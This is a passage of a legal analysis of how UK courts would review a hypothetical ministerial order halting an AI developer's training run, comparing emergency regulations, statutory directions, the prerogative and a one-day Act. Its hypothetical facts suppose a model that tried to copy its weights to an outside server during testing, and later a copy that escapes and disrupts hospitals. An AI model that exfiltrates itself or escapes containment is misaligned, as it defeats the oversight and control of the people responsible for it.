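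Judges can also limit a quashing order to the future. An unlawful halt would then remain valid for the period before it was quashed. This would protect a data centre operator that had switched off its machines, and officials who had entered a laboratory, from claims that they acted without authority. It could also leave a manager who had disobeyed the halt open to prosecution, and make it harder for the AI company to recover its losses.

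The 2022 Act requires the judge to consider the nature of the legal flaw, the effect on good administration, and the interests of both those who would benefit from quashing and those who have relied on the order. The judge must also consider anything the minister has promised to do. The government wanted a presumption in favour of the new powers, but dropped it during the bill's passage. The High Court has suspended its orders in difficult cases. In 2024 it held that ministers had exceeded their powers by making regulations that let the police restrict more protests, but it left the regulations in force while the government appealed.

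Suppose a judge rules on the twelfth day that the example order is unlawful because the minister never considered a narrower research ban. Neither side's experts can rule out an escape. The judge could quash the research ban at once and delay quashing the rest for five days, on condition that the minister used the time to make a lawful order or give this one up. That would be sensible, but an 18-day delay would not, because the whole order would have run its course by then and the company would get no practical benefit from winning.

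If the company had won on Convention rights, it would have another objection, because the court is itself a public authority under section 6. In *RR*, Lady Hale quoted Lord Bingham's view that a court could never properly act in a way that the section made unlawful. The 2022 Act says that a judge "may" suspend a quashing order, so the judge does not have to keep a disproportionate halt in place. A minister could reply that a few more days may be proportionate even if the full 30 are not, because the danger of an uncontrolled restart is a new fact for the judge to weigh. That reply is convincing for a short delay while the minister replaces the order, but much less so for a long one.

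A judge might also refuse to quash the order at all. Since 2015, courts in England and Wales have had to refuse a remedy if it is highly likely that the result would have been substantially the same without the minister's mistake, unless there is an exceptional public interest in granting the remedy. If the minister failed to consult the company but already had all its evidence, government lawyers would say that consultation would have changed nothing. The company should answer with specifics, for example that its engineers would have shown the minister that the alleged escape was a scheduled backup.

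The 2022 Act's new powers do not apply in Scotland, where lawyers call quashing "reduction". A developer in Edinburgh could therefore still rely on what Lord Phillips said about misleading the public.

### Parliament can put the halt back

The suspects' victory in *Ahmed* was short-lived. The *Terrorist Asset-Freezing (Temporary Provisions) Act 2010* (2010) became law on 10 February 2010, six days after the court refused to suspend its quashing order. The Act provided that the terrorism orders, including the one the court had quashed, "are deemed to have been validly made". Parliament gave itself until the end of the year to pass a permanent law and did so in December.

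Parliament could do the same for a halt order, perhaps in a day. The company could then seek only a declaration of incompatibility. But the government would have to explain the halt to MPs and peers, which is roughly what the judges in *Ahmed* had wanted. If it argued that a dangerous model might escape, it would probably get the votes.

A developer can protect itself a little by suing early. In 2013 the Court of Appeal quashed regulations under which jobseekers could lose benefits for refusing unpaid work, after a challenge by Caitlin Reilly, a graduate sent to work in Poundland. Parliament quickly passed an Act that retrospectively made the penalties valid. The next year the High Court declared that Act incompatible with the right to a fair hearing because it had defeated claims already before the courts. Ministers eventually corrected it with a remedial order. A company that sued before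 Parliament validated a halt to its work could make the same complaint, but one that sued later might not be able to.

### A Strasbourg judgment, years later

A company that got nothing useful from a declaration could then apply to the European Court of Human Rights. Unlike a declaration, a judgment there would bind the UK, and a committee of European governments would supervise the UK's compliance.

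Few applications get that far. In 2024 the Strasbourg court allocated 478 new applications against the UK to its judges and gave three judgments in UK cases, one of which found a breach. The Ministry of Justice presents these figures as evidence of the UK's good record, which is partly fair, but they also show that any single applicant is unlikely to get a judgment.

Claimants who win can still wait years for the law to change. In 2021 the Strasbourg court ruled for a social worker who had given evidence in a family case and had no effective way to obtain damages for the judge's treatment of them. The government announced in July 2025 that it would amend the Human Rights Act to allow such awards, according to the UK Government's *Draft Human Rights Act 1998 (Remedial) Order 2026*. Parliament's human rights committee was still reporting on the change in June 2026, in its *Draft Human Rights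 Act 1998 (Remedial) Order* (2026). By the time an AI developer won a similar case, its model would probably be worth very little. The developer could still want compensation, and later developers could rely on the ruling to challenge another halt.

### Leaving the Convention or repealing the Act

Some politicians want to remove most of these human rights remedies. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised that a Conservative government would leave the Convention and repeal the Human Rights Act. Reform UK has promised the same. Later that month MPs voted by 154 to 96 against letting its leader, Nigel Farage, introduce a bill to withdraw from the Convention.

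Neither party was in government in December 2026, and both the Convention and the Act were still in force. The Labour government's policy, which the Ministry of Justice had set out a year earlier, was to stay in the Convention and seek changes to how courts apply it to migration and criminal justice. The government called membership essential for sharing intelligence and evidence with European partners. Changes to migration law would make almost no difference to an AI developer relying on its property rights. The next general election need not be held until August 2029.

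A new government would have to give six months' notice to leave the Convention. A company could still challenge a halt in Strasbourg if it was imposed before the UK left. Leaving would also cause a problem in Northern Ireland, where the Belfast Agreement commits the UK to letting people enforce the Convention in the courts.

Leaving the Convention and repealing the Human Rights Act would have different effects. If the UK left the Convention but kept the Act, British judges could still apply the Act's rights, and the company would lose only its route to Strasbourg. If Parliament repealed the Act but the UK stayed in the Convention, the company could go to Strasbourg but could not ask a British judge to quash a halt merely because it breached A1P1. It would also find it much harder to argue in a British court that a milder order would have been enough. It could still use *Ahmed*, because the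 judges in that case quashed the terrorism order under the principle of legality, a common law principle older than the Act.

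## The example order tested in four legal forms

The 30-day halt would be most likely to survive a legal challenge if it were imposed by an Act of Parliament passed in one day, and least likely if a minister imposed it under the royal prerogative. Emergency regulations and a direction under an ordinary statute fall between the two.

To keep the comparison fair, the facts are the same for each legal form, and they are fairly favourable to the minister. During a test, the model tried to copy its weights to an outside server and failed. The AI Security Institute thinks the model could succeed after about four more months of training. No other British model the Institute has tested has made such an attempt. The minister gave the company a summary of the assessment and two days to reply. The official file contains reasons for stopping the training run and locking the weights, but none for suspending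 the related research.

The table rates the company's chances of getting a court to quash each part of the order. "Likely" means the company should expect to win, "arguable" means either side could win, and "unlikely" means the minister should expect to win.

| Legal form | Quashing the training stop and the lock on the weights | Quashing the research ban |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency regulations | Arguable | Likely |
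| Direction under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, once in force | Arguable | Likely |
| Prerogative order | Likely | Likely |
| Direction under a one-day Act | Unlikely | Arguable |
| One-day Act that imposes the halt itself | Impossible | Impossible |

### Emergency regulations

The company's strongest ground is illegality, because it can argue that no emergency was "about to occur" under the Civil Contingencies Act. The minister has a decent answer, since this model has already tried to escape. The judge would decide independently what the phrase means, but would defer considerably to the minister on how close the model was to succeeding. Four months is still a long time for something "about to occur", so either side could win.

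The company would also argue that the regulations were unnecessary. *The Amber Book*, the Cabinet Office's guide to how central government handles crises, tells the department in charge to confirm with its lawyers that existing powers are not enough. The department may then consider emergency powers if there is too little time to legislate normally or a practical barrier to doing so. The company should ask for the record of this assessment. The government could withhold the legal advice, which is privileged, but an official would still have to explain what the department concluded. If nobody had made the assessment, the company would have good evidence that the minister never properly considered whether the regulations were necessary.

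In July 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act (2004) Post-Implementation Review* described these powers as "a last resort" for "the most serious of emergencies". Neither phrase is a legal test, but the company could cite both when asking why Parliament could not legislate in the four months available. Officials could also make simpler mistakes through inexperience, and could easily forget to appoint an emergency coordinator. Mason points out in *When war comes home* that no civil servant, judge or MP remembers operating under powers like these.

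The judge would see the statement at the start of the regulations, the advice to the minister and the Institute's test report, part of it in a closed hearing. If the company won by arguing that no emergency was "about to occur", the judge would quash all the regulations, perhaps after a few days' delay. If it won only because nobody had explained the research ban, the judge could remove the ban and leave the rest in place.

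### A direction under an ordinary statute

Suppose the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill has become law, its directions power is in force, and the company owns its data centre. The company would argue that the minister had used a cyber security power to control AI research, which is an improper purpose under *Padfield*. It would also argue, following *Ahmed*, that general statutory words are not enough to close a laboratory.

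The test result helps the minister here too. A model that tries to send itself to an outside server arguably threatens other people's networks, so stopping the training run could fit the Bill's purpose. Most of the suspended research poses no such threat, so the company should expect to be able to resume it.

The UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes a government proposal to describe the directions as available "in particular circumstances involving a risk to national security interests". If that wording survived, the minister would stress "risk", which is a low threshold, and the company would stress "particular circumstances", which suggests something more specific than a general fear of AI. The test result probably satisfies either reading.

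The company might also cite the shutdown clause that MPs proposed in May 2026. The text, in ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment*, would have allowed regulations giving ministers "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres or the AI systems in them. The company would argue that the clause would have been unnecessary if the Bill's directions already allowed a shutdown. The argument is appealing but carries little legal weight, because MPs often propose clauses just to make the law clearer, and they never voted on this one.

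A judge would not defer to the minister on what the statute allows and could decide that point mostly from public documents. The secret test results would matter more to the property claim, where the judge decides proportionality but gives the minister's forecast considerable respect. If the challenge succeeded, the court would quash the direction but leave the statute intact. The minister could then issue a narrower direction the same day, isolating only the machines used for training.

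The company's position would be worse under a statute that expressly allowed a halt. ControlAI's draft bill, for example, would require the minister to consider how severe and imminent the risk was and how a direction would affect the company's lawful activities. If the minister had considered both, the company would have to rely on proportionality, and on these facts it would probably lose on the training run.

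### A prerogative order

The company should win this case without disputing the Institute's findings. It would argue that the Crown has no prerogative power to close a private laboratory in peacetime, and that under *De Keyser* the Civil Contingencies Act has displaced any such power. A court decides for itself whether a prerogative power exists, even in national security cases.

The judge could therefore assume that the secret assessment was entirely true and still quash the order. The case would need few documents and probably no closed hearing or special advocate, so a court could hear it within days. If ministers used an Order in Council, the company should not rely on Convention rights, because that argument could lead only to a declaration of incompatibility.

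A senior minister can sign emergency regulations alone when an Order in Council would take too long. The minister might still argue that events had moved too fast for any statute, but it is hard to imagine a danger so sudden that only the prerogative would be quick enough.

### A one-day Act

An Act that named the laboratory and closed it would give the company the least to challenge, but might take longer to pass. The bill could be hybrid, meaning that it treats one private interest differently from others of the same kind, and Parliament normally lets those affected petition against a hybrid bill. Both Houses could vote to skip the petitioning stage. Ministers would more likely avoid the problem by taking a general power to direct AI developers, like the one they took over steel companies in 2025.

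If the Act gave the minister a choice, the company's strongest ground would be its right to its possessions under A1P1. It would ask the judge to read the Act as allowing only proportionate directions. Deference would be at its highest, because Parliament would have passed the Act with this danger in mind. The judge would see the Institute's assessment and the reasons for the direction. In *SC* (2021), a case about child tax credit, the Supreme Court held that judges may consider whether Parliament looked at an issue but not how well it reasoned. The company could therefore probably point out that MPs had not seen the full assessment, but could not argue that they had debated it badly.

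On these facts a court would almost certainly uphold the training stop. The research ban would be more doubtful, because the minister still has no recorded reason for it. The lack of a recorded reason weakened the Scottish government's position in the churches case, although a court would give less weight to a company's property than to worship. If the company won its challenge to the research ban, the judge would quash that part of the direction.

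If the Act itself imposed the halt, the company could get at most a declaration of incompatibility. It is unlikely to get one for a 30-day stop to training, but might for the research ban. The halt would stay in force either way, and the company would get no damages.

### Whether lawyers agree

No lawyer or scholar appears to have published a full analysis of how a UK court would review an AI shutdown order. The published debate is mostly about whether ministers have the power to make one. *Preparing for AI emergencies*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's report, lists the powers the think tank wanted in an AI bill. The bill would let ministers demand information from AI companies, direct what they do and, if necessary, restrict access to their models.

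If an AI system were cutting off the electricity supply, emergency regulations could let ministers direct almost anyone to do almost anything. The think tank's broader claim that the government lacked the emergency powers for AI-enabled disasters, which TIME reported in September 2025, is therefore too strong for a disaster that has already started. Lord Clement-Jones was more accurate in saying that ministers lacked "clear" statutory power. The law is least clear before a disaster, which is when the minister in the example wants to act.

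The proposal to restrict access would have done little in the example, because the model is still in training and the public cannot use it. A power to direct what companies do would be much more useful.

### If only one of several similar developers has to stop

If two other laboratories' models had also tried to copy themselves during the Institute's tests, and the minister had taken no action against either laboratory, *Bank Mellat* would become the company's best precedent against regulations or a direction. The company should expect to win unless the minister had recorded a good reason for treating it differently, perhaps that its model was months closer to succeeding. Against an Act that imposed the halt itself, the same argument could lead only to a declaration of incompatibility.

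The Institute can compare only the models it has tested. According to LBC, the Financial Times reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had withheld its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, from the Institute and offered it only to vetted American organisations. A minister could therefore stop a developer that had cooperated with testing while leaving alone one that had not.

A court would probably accept that. Ministers have to act on the evidence they have, and an untested model differs from one known to be dangerous. But the judge should ask whether the minister had at least requested access to the rival's model. If not, the company could fairly say that only its own openness set it apart from the rival.

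### If nobody heard the company, although there was time

Suppose instead that officials spent three weeks drafting the order and never contacted the company. A court would likely find a direction unfair, since under *Bank Mellat* ministers must hear an identifiable target unless they have a good reason not to. The same challenge to emergency regulations would be only arguable, because courts are slower to require consultation before legislation. It would be stronger if the regulations applied to a single laboratory. It would fail against an Act, since courts do not review how Parliament passes one.

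A company that won on fairness might still be unable to restart its training run, because the minister could hear the company, consider its reply and make the same order again. In England and Wales, the company could also lose under the statutory rule against granting a remedy that would make no difference. That rule does not apply in Scotland, so the fairness argument is slightly more useful to a laboratory there.

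### If ministers renew the order for a sixth month

If ministers were on their sixth set of emergency regulations, the company should expect to win unless a permanent law was nearly ready or the danger had become more pressing. But six months is not automatically too long. Under ControlAI's draft, a single direction could last that long without renewal, so a court would have much less reason to object.

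The government's view that AI is advancing quickly would also start to weaken its case. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that the Institute told the Prime Minister in November 2026 that AI systems able to improve themselves without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". If progress is that fast, the locked model might be unremarkable after six months, with more capable ones running in other countries, and the company would ask what the lock was still preventing.

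The minister could reply that an old model that can escape is still dangerous. That reply is good if the Institute has recently tested the model against current defences. If the last test was before the first order, the company should have a strong proportionality case against a direction under any statute that leaves the minister a choice. The company could also arguably get a declaration against an Act that kept extending the halt.

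### If the order also bans publication

If the order also banned publishing research, the company could rely on freedom of expression, which would be its strongest Convention claim. A court would likely quash a general publication ban in regulations or a direction, but would probably uphold one limited to instructions for reproducing the dangerous behaviour.

The company could cite the Prime Minister's own policy to challenge a general ban. One of the principles he wants other countries to accept is that developers should be "open about what they know and quick to report incidents", according to 10 Downing Street. The minister would correctly reply that a company can report an incident to the government without publishing it, but under the same principle the public should also be told about the risks. Other laboratories might also need to read the paper to find the same defect in their own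 models.

If a one-day Act let the minister suspend "research" without mentioning publication, a judge could read it as covering only experiments. Parliament would have to be explicit if it wanted to stop scientists from describing work they had already done.

### If the danger is only a forecast

Without the test result, the minister might have little more than the public, four-page letter that the AI Security Institute (2026) sent to the Prime Minister on 29 November. According to The Straits Times, the Institute wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was "no reliable evidence" they would be adequate for much more capable systems. This is a serious warning from an expert body, but it is about frontier AI in general and gives no reason to stop one company this month.

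Without the test result, the company would likely defeat emergency regulations, because no specific event is about to occur. A direction under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would probably fail too, since the minister could not connect this training run with a threat to any network. Parliament could still pass an Act based on a forecast, but a minister using a power in that Act would need a reason for choosing this developer.

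The minister could point to harm that AI is already causing, but criminals' use of other AI tools would give a judge almost no evidence about whether the company's unreleased model was likely to escape. The Prime Minister told MPs that November had seen more AI-assisted cyberattacks than the previous six months combined. One had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take some services offline, but the authorities did not yet know who was behind it, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

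At the other extreme, suppose a copy of the model has escaped and is disrupting hospitals. The company could no longer deny there was an emergency, but it could argue that stopping the training run would not bring the escaped copy back. The minister would have to show that more training might cause a second escape, or that the laboratory had to stop so investigators could preserve evidence. The research ban would be even harder to defend, because it could prevent the people who understand the model from helping to contain it.

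### If someone can train the same model abroad

The company's best evidence on this point is the government's own refusal of a shutdown power in September 2026. Lloyd (2026), in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*, reports the government's warning that people in other countries could still develop or misuse models that Britain had blocked. Under the proportionality test, the company would argue that the order barely serves its aim and so cannot justify the burden it imposes.

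It could add that other governments are unlikely to follow. The Associated Press contrasted the Prime Minister's warning with Donald Trump's view that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. The UK hopes for an international agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027, long after a 30-day order would have ended.

The statement helps the company less than it seems to, because it concerned cutting off British users, not stopping a British laboratory. The minister can also define the aim more modestly, as reducing the chance that this model escapes from this data centre. A measure can serve that aim even if it has no effect on laboratories in California.

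Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, made this reply in political terms when he supported the MPs' shutdown clause. Computer Weekly reported him as saying that the UK was "not truly sovereign on AI" if it could not "pull the plug" on threats on its own soil. The legal version is stronger, because the Strasbourg court expects states to regulate dangerous activities within their territory. A chemical plant in Teesside, for example, must follow safety rules even if there are unsafe plants overseas.

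But an explosion at a chemical plant abroad would not hurt anyone in Teesside, whereas a model that escaped from a data centre in Norway could reach a British hospital in seconds. Reducing the risk on UK soil is therefore less useful for software than for chemicals. It still helps, because British officials can inspect a laboratory here, lock its weights and check that it obeys the order, which they cannot do abroad without the other country's cooperation.

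The deciding fact is probably where the weights are. If the only copies are in the UK, locking them would force the company to rebuild the model abroad, which could take many months and cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so the halt would achieve a great deal. If the company already has a copy in Norway and can continue there the next morning, the halt achieves very little unless it also covers the Norwegian run.

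Extending the order abroad would be difficult. Emergency regulations apply only to the parts of the UK they name, and courts presume that a statute does not apply to conduct overseas unless Parliament has made clear that it does. Even ControlAI's draft would not criminalise work done wholly outside the UK. It would cover a project if a substantial part of the technical or organisational work took place in the UK, so engineers in London could not avoid it just by renting servers in Norway.

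The argument from development abroad is therefore unlikely to defeat a first halt on its own if the weights are only in the UK. It becomes arguable if a copy exists abroad or if ministers keep renewing the order. It is strongest against the research ban, because scientists can take their knowledge abroad even if they leave the weights behind.

### Whether the halt ends before the case does

The company might never get a full hearing while the order is in force. A judge could suspend the order until the hearing, but is unlikely to do so if the minister has credible evidence of irreversible danger. So the training run would probably stay stopped for as long as the case lasted.

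Ordinary cases take far longer than 30 days. In August 2025, the charity Global Action Plan and the campaign group Foxglove challenged the government's approval of a large data centre in Buckinghamshire (Global Action Plan, 2025). They got permission for a full hearing only in January 2026. By then, ministers had admitted a "serious logical error" and accepted that a court should quash the approval, but the developer was still defending it, according to Leigh Day's *Government admits to “serious error” as permission granted for legal case* (2026). This was a planning case with no great urgency, so it is only a rough guide. If ministers made a similar admission about a halt order, they could withdraw the order themselves.

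A halt case would move faster. The judge could order a rolled-up hearing, which considers permission and the full arguments together. But any secret evidence would slow the case down. Even on an expedited timetable, the BBC case took more than 30 days to reach the main hearing. The 2019 dispute over the suspension of Parliament ended sooner, but it depended on a legal question and involved no secret evidence.

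So the company should ask the judge to decide first whether the minister had the power to make the order. A court could probably decide that within the month, especially if the minister had relied on the prerogative, but it probably couldn't resolve a dispute about what the model did in a classified test in that time. If the company's case depends on the Institute's evidence, even an unlawful halt is therefore likely to last the full 30 days.

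Once the order expires, the claim may become academic, as Dolan's did. The company could keep the dispute alive by claiming damages under the Human Rights Act, normally within a year. A1P1 allows only interference that the law provides for, so the company could argue in that claim that the minister never had the power to make the order. Even if the company won, a judge might decide that the ruling was compensation enough and award no damages.

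Many companies would probably not challenge the order in court. If the model will still be valuable in a month, waiting may cost less than suing a government that also controls access to public contracts and may soon regulate the industry. The company might instead offer the Institute better access in return for a promise not to renew the order. A minister could then stop one laboratory after another for 30 days at a time without a court deciding whether the orders were lawful.
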